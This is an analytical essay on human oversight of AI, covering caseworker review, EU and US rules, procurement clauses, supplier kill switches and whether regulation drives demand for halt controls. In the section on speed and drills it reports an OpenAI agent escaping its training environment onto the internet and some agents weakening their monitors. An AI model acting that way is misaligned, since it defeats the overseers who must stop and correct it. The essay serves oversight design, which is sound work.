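Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) that these policies can themselves cause harm. He surveyed 40 of them and concluded that people are unable to provide the required oversight, so the policies legitimise flawed systems. For example, an agency with doubts about a fraud detector can buy it anyway because a caseworker will check the results. If the caseworker misses an error, the supplier and the agency's leaders can blame her, even though the leaders chose the tool and decided how much time she had.

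The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that human overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the proposal before the agency adopts the system.

His objection applies most clearly where human review replaces other safeguards, as it can under the US personnel agency's advice on hiring tools. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI. The objection is weaker against M-25-21 and the AI Act as a whole, because both also require testing and monitoring of the system itself.

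Green's critics can also point out that people do more than catch errors. A caseworker can listen to an explanation that doesn't fit any field in the software, and claimants can hold her to account, as they could not sensibly do with a program. These are good reasons to keep the caseworker, but they do not show that she will protect claimants from a faulty tool.

The experiments also concern single outputs, while a decision to halt or suspend a system can rest on totals. Michigan's staff warned their director that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. A manager can see that pattern in a weekly report even if every caseworker misses the mistakes in individual files. Evidence that people are bad at overriding single outputs is therefore weaker evidence that they cannot tell when to stop a system.

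### What effective oversight depends on

Melanie Fink's chapter on Article 14, as summarised by Universiteit Leiden (2026), groups the requirements for effective oversight into the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. Fink warns against assuming that adding human oversight automatically makes decisions safer or fairer. A caseworker may have full authority to change a refusal and understand what the score means, but still approve almost everything because she has 14 seconds per file.

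The supplier can make a system easier to understand but does not set the caseworker's targets. Laux and Ruschemeier find that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. They also see difficulties in enforcing the duty to enable awareness of this bias. A regulator can check that a warning appeared on the screen, but not whether anyone heeded it. The buyer's duties under Article 26 partly fill the gap, but they set no limit on an overseer's caseload.

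Better interfaces can improve comprehension. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* recommends designs that help users keep a stable, independent standard of evidence. An agency might do this by asking caseworkers for their own view before showing them the tool's recommendation.

Explanations have had mixed results. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, reports that fairness explanations made decisions fairer. But the Commission's experiment also explained each grade, and the professionals still discriminated. The parole study measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which counts agreement with good advice as well as bad. A buyer would learn more from separate figures for agreement with good advice and with bad advice.

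Training may help too. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point a hypothetical target to identify, then showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. Compared with 702 demographically similar members of the public in nine countries, the cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm. They had received military training and instruction in AI, but the study's design can't show that this caused the difference. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the public had done the experiment earlier, when people may have been less used to AI.

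The content of overseers' training matters as much as the amount. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers practise on cases where the system is known to be wrong, which the Spanish regulator's "forced error" mode would allow. It also recommends showing them the system's confidence level and limits when they make a decision.

The same work argues that overriding should not hurt the career of an overseer whose employer measures how many cases she completes. The Commission's researchers interviewed 13 of their participants. These professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer instructions on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. An employer that wants recruiters to reject a biased shortlist has to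 tell them so, give them time to do it and show them the results.

### Testing the people and the system together

Interfaces, training and authority are meant to improve decisions, and a buyer can measure those decisions directly by giving its own staff a realistic set of test cases with known errors, at their normal pace of work. It then counts how many wrong outputs the staff correct and how many correct outputs they change to wrong ones.

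The test needs enough planted errors to be informative. If staff catch 8 of 10, their true detection rate could plausibly be between about 44% and 97%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. These are 95% confidence intervals, and they assume that the planted errors resemble real ones. Staff who know they are being tested may also pay more attention than usual, so the results are likely to overstate the share of errors they normally catch.

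One test before launch is not enough, because people's habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research by Stevenson on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old practice. If an agency tests its caseworkers only in the first month, the results may no longer reflect how they work by the end of the year.

### Speed, reach and drills

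Even an alert overseer with full authority may act too late. The rules differ in what they specify about how quickly a stop must work, what it must cover and whether anyone must rehearse it.

| Rule | Speed | Reach | Drills |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU trading law (RTS 6) | Immediate cancellation | Any or all unexecuted orders, on any or all connected venues | Yearly test under heavy load |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No figure | The system; no mention of other agents it has set to work | None specified |
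| M-25-21 | No figure | The AI functionality | Testing before deployment, but no stop drill |
| OCC framework for bank examiners | No figure | The system; a bank may also document what an agent can access | A bank may test how it would suspend the system |

Outside trading, a buyer could satisfy the wording of most of these rules without ever measuring how long its AI takes to stop. California's governor went further on testing in a September 2026 order, telling state officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026).

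In the incident in Stan's title, most of the delay came after staff had been alerted. On 20 September an OpenAI agent reached the public internet from a training environment that should have prevented it. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query to an outside chatbot, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

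On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release. They include a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes that system and says it connects to every research job that runs a model. OpenAI designed it so that model output also stops if the control system itself goes down.

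This commitment is far more exact than anything in Article 14 or M-25-21, but the 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to intervene. Even if OpenAI's staff had had this control in September and used it as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the agent would have been online for more than 15 minutes. Detecting the problem and acknowledging the alert would have taken about 96% of that time.

The figure applies to OpenAI's own research jobs, so a company that buys an agent built on an OpenAI model cannot assume its agent would stop as quickly. To stop it, the supplier may have to reach a copy of the model in another company's data centre. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that large models run across many data centres designed to avoid single points of failure, and that the developer may not control them all.

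A buyer can work out how quickly it must be able to stop an AI system from the harm it can tolerate. The bank's payments agent, for example, makes ten payments a minute. If the bank can tolerate at most 20 wrong payments, it has two minutes to stop the agent after the first mistake. A halt that takes 35 seconds would leave 85 seconds to notice the problem and decide what to do. People can't reliably do that so quickly, so the bank would have to depend on its automatic limits. For a tool that ranks job applicants once a week, a halt that takes an hour would be fast enough.

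OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the systems monitoring them, so a buyer's ability to override or stop an AI system is not enough to prove that the buyer controls it.

### What would count as evidence

A buyer that wants proof that its staff can stop the system could start with a timed test. The supplier and the buyer would run the system in a test environment at its normal workload, introduce a fault without telling the staff on duty, and record when the alert arrived, when someone decided to stop the system and when the last action took place. If the system works at night, they should run the test then as well as during office hours. They should also check every connected tool and agent, because the main screen could show "stopped" while a scheduled task was still sending letters.

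The test should produce a list of times and leftover actions, which is much harder to fake than a sentence in a manual. The buyer could set a pass mark in advance, such as no more than 20 payments after the fault. The buyer should repeat the test after any major change to the model or its permissions, and keep the halt control and the records where the agent can't alter them.

The buyer needs a record of each override that shows what the system produced, what the person changed and why, and how the case turned out. It also needs someone to independently recheck a random sample of the outputs that staff accepted, because the override log leaves out the errors that everybody missed. If 45 of 50 logged overrides were right but 8% of the accepted outputs in the sample were wrong, the overseers have good judgement when they intervene but do not intervene often enough. Letting staff record their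 reasons quickly in a structured form would keep the record useful without making an override much more work than an acceptance.

Finally, the buyer could ask for a working fallback and test it on an ordinary day. A benefits agency might switch off its tool and have staff assess that day's claims by hand. If they finish only 300 of 1,000 claims, the agency can train more people, arrange a simpler backup tool or decide in advance which claims to handle first. Without that preparation, a manager who sees the tool making mistakes has a strong reason to leave it running.

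## How a buyer's legal duty becomes a demand on the supplier

A buyer can run a timed halt test only if the supplier has built a halt control and agreed to let the buyer try it. First, compliance staff turn the legal duty into a requirement. Purchasing staff then put it into the tender and the contract, the supplier builds or documents a control, and the buyer tests it. If one of these steps fails, the buyer may have a duty to stop a system but no practical way to do it.

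### Oklahoma's rule for AI agents

The State of Oklahoma's *Use of AI Agents and Agentic Systems Standard*, which took effect on 30 July 2026 and binds state agencies, contains most of these steps. Agencies must be able to pause, disable or deactivate an AI agent, or revoke its access, if, for example, it acts outside its approved scope. Before deploying an agent, an agency must write down how it would do this. The contract must identify the product's "ability to pause, disable, or revoke agent access".

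The standard ranks agents from level 0, for those that only find or summarise information, to level 5, for those that delegate work to other agents. From level 3, where agents start to carry out approved actions themselves, the hosting platform must be able to suspend them automatically when defined triggers occur. All agents must also have a fail-safe that makes them stop and call a person when they meet a situation nobody has defined.

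Suppose the state's transport department wants an agent that reads complaints about potholes, opens a repair ticket for each and routes it to a crew. A compliance officer reads the standard and writes a requirement that the duty manager be able to stop the agent within one minute. The purchasing team puts this requirement in the tender and the contract, and the winning supplier adds a pause button. During acceptance testing, the department presses the button and checks that no new tickets appear.

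The compliance officer has to set the one-minute limit, because the standard doesn't include a time limit. The standard also doesn't require anyone to test the pause, though it does require a tested rollback or remedy before an agent may take irreversible actions without a person approving each one. The department could therefore sign a contract that lists a pause function and never learn how long the pause takes to work.

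Agencies had 90 days, until 28 October 2026, to register existing agents at level 3 or above, put them under access controls and name an official responsible for each. They had to suspend any agent that didn't meet these requirements by then. The rule therefore applies to agents that agencies bought years ago, but it doesn't change the existing contracts for those agents.

### Purchases that never go through a tender

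A requirement in a tender template doesn't affect products that the buyer gets some other way. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities and concluded that cities most often acquire AI without a formal tender. Staff pay for small purchases by card, sign up for free services, accept donated software, or "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated.

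Cities set price thresholds so that reviewers can focus on the purchases that put the most money at risk. In one city, departments could spend tens of thousands of dollars on a purchase with little central oversight. Cheap AI tools can still be unsafe, and an employee there used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to its supplier. People who buy below the threshold usually accept the supplier's terms unchanged, and those who piggyback on another agency's contract often can't add new ones.

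A hypothetical city uses 40 AI tools and adds a halt clause to its tender template. It got 12 of the tools free, 10 as additions to software it already had, and 8 through other governments' contracts. The clause could therefore apply only to the other 10, and only when the city next puts them out to tender.

The real proportions are unknown because the seven cities were mostly large and the researchers found them through personal contacts. But the same routes appear in Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* (2025), which draws on conversations with more than fifty practitioners and experts in the United States, Europe and elsewhere. They described AI arriving through free pilots, grants, academic partnerships and features built into existing tools.

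Oklahoma closed one of these routes in July 2026 by banning agencies from buying AI with a purchasing card. The Oklahoma Office of Management and Enterprise Services' notice to purchasing officers, *AI products unavailable on P-card* (2026), requires agencies to get approval from the state's chief information officer and use a purchase order instead. This adds paperwork even for a harmless $20 subscription, although the chief information officer can match the depth of the review to the risk.

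Bundled AI is harder to control because buyers often sign the contract before the AI exists. Six of the 19 city employees described trouble disabling AI features embedded in software their city needed. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. A city would find it much harder to replace its payroll software than a video-call service.

State officials still ask suppliers for a way to turn AI off. In StateTech's *State and Local Security Leaders Share How They Handle Vendor AI Use* (2026), Maine's security chief, Charles Rote, describes asking for a setting that does this if a security problem arises. He adds that suppliers want to advertise the AI. David Resler of GovRAMP, which vets the security of cloud products for state and local governments, says some products have a single switch, while others let an administrator turn AI off for one agency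 and leave it on for another. GovRAMP also notifies participating agencies when generative AI is added to the part of a product that handles their data. An agency can then ask about stopping the feature before its staff come to depend on it.

Long contracts also delay new requirements. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) describes a set of more than 600 state AI contracts with an average length of seven years. Oklahoma's general AI policy, the *Use of AI in Oklahoma State Government Standard*, warns that older statewide contracts may have no AI terms and leaves each agency to negotiate whatever is missing. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in public spaces, recommends sunset clauses, under which a city must make a new decision to keep a system.

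### Reviewers without knowledge or power

When a purchase does get a review, the reviewer has to understand the rule, ask the right questions and be able to refuse the purchase. In one of the cities Johnson and colleagues studied, a supplier told an IT director that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. City policy made AI reviews mandatory, so she turned the product down. In other cities the reviewers had no final say, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier did not meet the city's standards.

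Compliance staff can also attach a control to the wrong rule. *Control 2.25*, judeper's unofficial guide to Microsoft's console for managing AI agents, lists OCC Bulletin 2026-13 among the regulations the console relates to. That bulletin contains the April 2026 guidance on model risk, which excludes agentic AI. A bank that copied the reference into its purchase requirements would cite guidance that doesn't apply to the product.

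Virginia has a more reliable way to turn rules into contract terms. Under the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan*, an agency first completes an impact assessment that commits it to particular testing, monitoring and oversight. It then assesses the supplier, and the results inform the contract requirements. If the agency commits in its impact assessment to letting a caseworker reverse any refusal, the purchasing team has a written reason to ask the supplier for that function.

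The supplier's answers may still be too vague to use. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 completed copies of the AI FactSheet, a list of 23 questions for suppliers. The GovAI Coalition, a network of US state and local governments, wrote the FactSheet to help public buyers. The paper also draws on interviews with nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Most of the FactSheets explained what the product was for, but 21 of the 39 gave no performance results. Several suppliers used the FactSheet to promote their products, which is understandable because the coalition publishes many of the answers in a searchable list.

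One supplier wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". An agency that has to oversee the product would need to know who reviews the results, whether they can change them, and how long they have for each case. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest using such answers to start a conversation, which is sensible as long as the conversation happens before the agency signs a contract. Johnson and colleagues found that cities had to sign contracts before they could use systems behind a paywall, and that once harms appeared, three employees regretted the terms they had agreed to.

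### What tenders and contracts ask for

Nobody appears to have counted how many AI tenders or contracts mention override, human review, suspension or shutdown. In the closest study, Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They found that 77% were boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability.

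Kim and Kesari had no category for override or halt, so terms on stopping could fall under any of these groups. But 2.4% of the provisions is only about 90, or fewer than one for every two contracts. If buyers rarely ask for bias testing, which has had years of publicity, they probably don't often ask for a halt control either. Kim and Kesari also report that neither Michigan's contract for MiDAS nor the contract to replace it had meaningful provisions for algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent performance audits.

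In November 2025, Alaska asked suppliers how they would add AI agents to the app residents use for state services. The agents would complete multi-step transactions for residents. The State of Alaska's *myAlaska Mobile Application Enhancement* (2025) asks suppliers to "provide mechanisms for human oversight, override, and correction", but this request does not mention a way to stop the agents. Alaska put the request under the heading of security, privacy and compliance without naming a rule that requires an override.

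Alaska was gathering information and did not commit itself to buying anything. According to Government Technology, the state later began a small internal trial.

Oakland, California, invited suppliers to run free 16-week AI pilots with city staff. The City of Oakland's *Request for Information (RFI)* promises a memorandum of understanding for each pilot, covering data rights, security and equity. A free pilot can therefore have written terms, which is better than the free sign-ups described above, but the city does not list stopping the system among the subjects covered.

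| Document | What it asks for | Kind of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska's request for information | Oversight, override and correction | Override |
| Oklahoma's rule on contracts for agents | Ability to pause, disable or revoke access | Halt; also helps an agency suspend use |
| Oklahoma's rule on platforms that host agents | Automatic suspension | Halt without waiting for a person |
| Oakland's request for free pilots | Terms on data rights, security and equity | None listed |

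Private buyers have begun to ask for more. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation Part 2* (2025) describes emerging "kill-switch" rights, which let a customer suspend an agent immediately if it behaves unpredictably or creates compliance risks, even if the supplier disagrees. These are contractual rights to suspend use, not halt controls. The law firm also describes a "shadow mode", in which the agent runs alongside the existing process without affecting live decisions. A buyer could use it to find mistakes before they hurt anyone. Morgan Lewis does not estimate how common either contract term is.

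Customers who accept standard terms get much less. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and Birhane (2026) analysed the terms of six generative AI services from the position of an EU consumer. All six disclaimed any assurance about quality, availability or suitability, even for paying customers. A large company can usually negotiate better terms, but a city employee who signs up with a purchasing card probably can't.

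Standard terms can also require the customer to oversee the AI. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), a study of AI suppliers' terms of service, quotes OpenAI's requirement that users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness". This requirement is reasonable for a draft email, which the user can read before sending. But it helps little when an agent acts before anyone has seen its output, unless the product can hold the action for approval.

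### The controls suppliers already sell

Large suppliers sell such controls. Microsoft lets an administrator block an AI agent for a whole organisation, uninstall it for particular users, or reject an agent that an employee has submitted for others to use. Microsoft doesn't cite any law when describing these controls, although it mentions the versions of its cloud service for government customers. Elsewhere, it presents its agent settings as a way to enforce "security, compliance, and governance standards" in general.

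Blocking an agent built with Microsoft's SharePoint or Foundry tools affects only its availability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The transport department might block its pothole agent, see it disappear from the chat window and find that it is still opening tickets. Deleting an agent permanently removes its associated files, which the department might need to work out what went wrong.

OpenAI's controls work on individual actions. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, an administrator can let ChatGPT only read from a connected app, or choose which actions it may take. The administrator can also decide whether actions the app gains later are switched on automatically, which partly solves the problem of features added after purchase. Some apps don't support these choices, so the administrator can only allow or refuse the whole app. Employees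 who build agents in ChatGPT decide when users have to approve an action, so a compliance officer who wants approval before every payment would have to check how each agent is set up.

ServiceNow sells software for managing companies' internal work. The release notes for its AI Control Tower include a "kill switch protocol" for containing agents. APMdigest's *ServiceNow Expands AI Control Tower* lists the kill switch under "Secure", as a response to agents that exceed their permissions. It mentions the EU AI Act and the standards body NIST under "Govern", where it describes five frameworks for assessing risk. Techzine's *ServiceNow moves beyond control tower to govern and kill enterprise AI* divides the features the same way. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Your company’s AI could delete everything in 9 seconds*, introduces the kill switch with an accident at a real company rather than a legal duty.

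| Control | Supplier | What it helps a buyer do | How the supplier presents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an agent | Microsoft | Suspend use | Ordinary administration |
| Limits on an app's actions; user approval | OpenAI | Prevent an action, or refuse it before it happens | Ordinary administration |
| Kill switch | ServiceNow | Halt | Security |
| Audit logs | OpenAI | Find out what happened | Support for customers' compliance programmes |
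| Risk frameworks | ServiceNow | Assess and document risks | Alignment with NIST and the EU AI Act |

In these documents, suppliers connect named rules and standards mostly with assessments and records, and they sell the ability to stop an agent as security or routine administration. The exception is Boswell, writing on ServiceNow's website, who maps seven ways of preventing or controlling AI features to the functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which is voluntary guidance on security in general. Boswell also says that a customer can present a decision not to use AI as an auditable choice.

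But a product's marketing doesn't show why the supplier built it. ServiceNow could have added its kill switch because banks kept asking for one before their examinations, then advertised it to everyone as protection against accidents. Settling the question would require seeing what customers requested before the feature existed.

### How demand spreads to buyers the rules do not bind

Shared contracts are the best-documented way for a contract term to spread from one buyer to others. In the data Kim and Kesari describe, states negotiated more than four in five AI contracts through NASPO ValuePoint, a programme in which one state agrees terms with a supplier and others adopt them. Whether dozens of governments get a halt control could therefore depend on whether the lead state asks for one, even if the others never think about it.

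Oklahoma's contracts could work similarly. The Oklahoma Office of Management and Enterprise Services opens its statewide contracts to cities, schools and universities. A school district that buys an agent through one of these contracts could get whatever pause control the state has negotiated, even though the state only encourages bodies outside the chief information officer's authority to adopt its AI rules.

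Buyers also copy each other's wording. Many of the employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed had taken language from the GovAI Coalition's template agreement, which requires suppliers to have a plan for AI incidents, remedy them, and let the government monitor and audit the system. Most of the cities picked only the terms that mattered most to them, so a term on stopping the system can easily be left out. The same could happen with the GSA clause. Zava urges private companies to borrow from it and recommends the terms on testing, notice of changes and access to replacement models, but does not mention the government's right to suspend use at any time.

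The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* lists further templates from the EU, Australia and elsewhere, and advises buyers to consider what suppliers can realistically accept. A buyer who copies a template also copies its weaknesses. For example, Sanchez-Graells, in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, criticises the EU template's promise of human oversight as "highly qualified", which lets a supplier argue that it has done enough.

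Voluntary standards can become compulsory for a supplier that wants to make a sale. In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST asks organisations to have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems that don't perform as intended, the same verbs as in President Trump's 2020 executive order. Nobody has to follow the framework, but Oklahoma's chief information officer can require an assessment against it before an agency uses a product. NIST's advice on generative AI, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *GV-6.2-007*, is to avoid "arbitrary or capricious termination" of critical AI services. An organisation that follows both documents needs a way to stop the system and a plan for carrying on without it.

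ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. An auditor can certify that a supplier has suitable policies, responsibilities and reviews, but the certificate does not show that a particular product halts on command. Aona AI's *AI Vendor Contract Clauses*, a template for buyers, would require suppliers to hold this certificate along with SOC 2, an auditor's report on a service provider's security and other controls. The template is not evidence that buyers use this wording, but Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often rely on SOC 2 and ISO certificates to judge a supplier's basic practices. This saves time and is a problem only if the agency accepts the certificate in place of a test.

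California may offer buyers something more specific. *California's AI Transparency Stack* (Hake, 2026) describes the state as betting that the rest of the market will reuse the evidence California obtains from suppliers, though this is still a prediction. If that evidence included timed halt tests, a small town could learn a lot from them for free, but it would have to repeat the tests if it connected the product to different systems.

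The idea that controls spread because customers share the same product is also conjecture. None of the product documents above links a stop control to a customer with a legal duty. A supplier that builds a pause button for Oklahoma might find it cheaper to include the button in every copy than to maintain two versions, but it could just as easily reserve the button for a more expensive edition.

The role of insurers is conjecture too. An insurer that covers losses from a company's AI agents could charge more or refuse cover if the company can't halt them. The effect would depend on what evidence the insurer accepted. A company could produce a certificate by filing paperwork, but to provide the results of a timed halt test it would have to get a working control from its supplier.

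## Is regulation the main source of demand for controllable AI?

A city that asks a supplier for a pause button may be obeying a rule, copying another buyer's contract or trying to avoid an expensive mistake. The request looks the same in each case. The claim that regulation is the main source of such requests depends on four premises:

1. Rules cover a large share of the AI that organisations buy.
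2. Those rules require an override or a halt, and not only paperwork.
3. Buyers pass the requirement on to their suppliers.
4. Without the rules, buyers would ask for much less.

"Regulation" here means mandates and supervisory guidance on how organisations control AI or similar software. It excludes general law on discrimination, negligence and contracts. Fear of lawsuits comes partly from law, but it would remain if legislators repealed every rule on AI oversight.

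### When a buyer pays for a control

A buyer that cares only about money should pay for a control when the control costs less than the expected loss it prevents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's AI agent has a 1% chance each year of a failure that would cost the company $2 million. A halt control would prevent 60% of that loss, so it is worth 0.01 × $2,000,000 × 0.6 = $12,000 a year. If the control costs $30,000 a year, the company won't buy it.

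Now suppose a law requires the control, and a company without it has a 5% chance each year of a $500,000 fine. The expected fine is $25,000 a year, which raises the control's value to $37,000, so the company buys it. Another company, whose agent could lose $20 million, values the control at $120,000 and would buy it even without the law.

With these figures, the law changes the decision only for companies that stand to lose between about $830,000 and $5 million. Companies with more at stake would buy the control even without the law. Those with less at stake would save money by risking the fine, unless the expected penalty rose to the full $30,000.

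The calculation counts only the buyer's own losses. If a failure does $20 million of harm but $18 million of it falls on job applicants who can't easily sue, the control averts $120,000 of harm a year but is worth only $12,000 a year to the buyer. A mandate can therefore add the most where a control mainly protects other people. Overrides of refused loans or benefits often mainly protect the applicants, while a halt on an agent that pays invoices protects the buyer's own bank account.

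A mandate can also lower the price of a halt. If a supplier responds by building one into every copy of its product, the price per customer might fall to $10,000, and the company with $2 million at stake would then pay for it voluntarily. That company could truthfully say that no law had influenced its decision.

Prices for a halt control are hard to find. Verdantix's *The Omnibus Might've Parked The EU AI Act For Now* cites an industry group's estimate of more than €200,000 to certify one high-risk system, plus about €100,000 a year for compliance staff. Those costs cover the EU AI Act as a whole and fall mainly on suppliers, so a halt control probably accounts for little of them. If a supplier had to spend €300,000 in a year, the €15 million fine alone would justify the expense only if the supplier saw at least a 2% chance of being fined.

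### How much of the market the rules cover

Nobody appears to have measured what share of AI purchases fall under rules on overriding or stopping AI. A rough estimate has to combine forecasts that use different definitions.

Gartner (2026), a market research firm, forecasts that the world will spend $2.59 trillion on AI in 2026. About 55% of that will go to infrastructure, such as servers and chips, much of which technology companies buy to run AI for their customers. The remaining $1.16 trillion covers software, services, models and security, and is a better guide to what ordinary buyers spend.

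Financial firms account for a large part of it. IDC (2024), another market research firm, expected them to provide more than 20% of worldwide AI spending between 2024 and 2028. Its analyst La Croce (2026), in *European AI Spending to Reach $290 Billion by 2029*, puts banking alone at 12.5% of the European market in 2026. Only a cruder figure is available for government and healthcare. IT-Online reports that central government, healthcare providers and three other industries together account for more than 20% of worldwide spending on information and communications technology, an average of more than 4% each.

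Most AI in these sectors does not fall under the strictest rules. In 2021 the European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk under the AI Act. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* classified 25.4% of 559 German start-ups as high-risk, judging each firm by its riskiest product. Among 111 generative AI start-ups, the share was 12%. The institute's earlier *Risk Classification Database* (2024) classified almost three in ten of 641 uses as high-risk, which is near the top of the published range. US federal agencies classify 12.3% of their AI uses as high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

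The table assumes that rules or guidance on control cover 10% to 25% of AI spending in government and healthcare, and up to 50% in finance. These rates are guesses. The upper rate is higher for finance because bank guidance and the EU's rules on digital services reach many systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk.

| Sector | Share of AI spending, excluding infrastructure | Covered, low guess | Covered, high guess |
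|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services | 20% | 2% | 10% |
| Central government | 4.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Healthcare | 4.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Total | 29% | 3% | 12% |

On these assumptions, the rules cover roughly $35 billion to $140 billion of spending. The estimate leaves out recruitment tools bought by shops and factories, which the AI Act will also cover. But it also applies American or European rules to the whole world and includes EU duties that don't apply yet. Even if the true figure is twice the high estimate, the rules cover less than a quarter of the market.

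US government purchases show how uncertain the spending data are. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, searched for federal contracts that mentioned AI in their descriptions and took effect between September 2023 and March 2026. The government had committed $7.2 billion to these contracts, which could eventually be worth $91.8 billion. This method misses AI built into ordinary software. Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* counts $5.6 billion for those three fiscal years, whereas Denford and colleagues had earlier found only $675 million in contracts from January 2022 to September 2023. The difference in dates can't plausibly explain the whole gap.

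The Defense Department held 98.9% of the potential value in the newer contracts, which leaves about $1 billion for all other agencies combined. M-25-21 exempts national security systems, so the best-known US rule on stopping AI may apply to only a small part of federal AI spending. But spending is a poor measure of how many people a rule protects, because a cheap tool that screens benefit claims can affect more people than an expensive one that schedules aircraft repairs.

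Coverage also depends on how agencies label their systems. FedScoop found that high-impact uses made up 59% of the inventory at Veterans Affairs and less than 1% at Health and Human Services. Some of that difference reflects what the two departments do. But AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a count based on government data, lists 110 uses that agencies presumed high-impact and then decided were not. Froude, who works for the advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026) that Homeland Security avoids the label for some tools by pointing out that a person reviews their output, a defence Froude considers a fallacy.

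The rules therefore cover too little of the market to be the main source of demand for controllable AI overall. It is much more plausible that they are the main source within finance and a few large government departments.

### What the rules lead buyers to ask for

Even among the buyers that rules cover, few must be able to halt an AI system. EU trading firms must have a kill function. Federal agencies only have to stop using noncompliant AI and, where practicable, have a fail-safe. The AI Act's override and interruption duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

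The federal fail-safe requirement has had little visible effect. Of the 445 high-impact uses that AI Analytics counted, agencies reported an established fail-safe for 37, one in progress for 81 and none needed for 10, and gave no answer for the other 317. AI Analytics does not treat a blank as a "no", since an agency may have built the control and not reported it. The count uses the 2025 inventory, so it may also miss work that agencies finished just before the April 2026 deadline.

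Bank supervisors had fifteen years to influence what buyers did. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains that the 2011 guidance drove substantial investment in compliance, especially in periodic validation, documentation and organising risk teams. A good validation can lead a bank to restrict a model, so this money was not necessarily wasted. But a bank could spend heavily on validation without buying any way to stop a system.

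Ethisphere (2026), which works with companies on ethics and compliance, found a similar preference for documents in a survey of 134 mostly large organisations. While 85% of their ethics and compliance teams had a written AI policy, only 32% monitored or audited how people used AI tools. Most expected a person to review AI output before anyone used it, but only 15% required staff to document AI-assisted work. A company without such records may review AI output but would struggle to prove it.

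Buyers can write a policy themselves, but they often need their suppliers' help to carry it out. According to Brookings, contractors worked on 72% of deployed federal AI uses whose developers are known. The available studies of public contracts and tenders found few terms that clearly required a way to stop the system, so agencies with a duty to be able to stop their AI don't reliably pass that duty on to suppliers.

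In Europe, some of the pressure on suppliers comes through customers' questionnaires. Sharma argues in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not* that suppliers outside the EU may first encounter the AI Act when a customer asks for evidence that it can safely buy and monitor the product. This is plausible, and it would extend the law's influence beyond the firms that regulators inspect. But a supplier can answer a question about human oversight by attaching a policy document, so the buyer may never find out whether the stop button works.

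### What buyers want for their own reasons

AI agents have given buyers more reason to want a way to stop their systems. A faulty agent can spend a company's money or delete its records within minutes, which is more serious than the embarrassment a faulty chatbot may cause. Knight Capital neglected such a control even though its own money was at risk, so companies with a reason to want one may still not buy it.

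Buyers also have to consider liability. According to CIMCON, the lender Earnest Operations agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general, whose office had found that the company's AI underwriting model produced racially discriminatory loan terms. The ability to override individual loan decisions would have been of limited use against such a pattern. The lender would have needed to notice the pattern and stop using the model.

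US lawsuits related to generative AI also grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT cited in American Banker, though from a low base, since few people used generative AI in 2021. The same report found large gaps in standard insurance policies. A control that prevents a loss is worth more to a buyer that would have to bear the loss itself.

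Security may be an even more common concern. In a corporate survey by Verdantix, 65% of respondents said data security was a significant factor slowing their adoption of AI. Companies with this concern have reason to limit what an AI system can access and to want a quick way to cut off that access, whatever the law requires.

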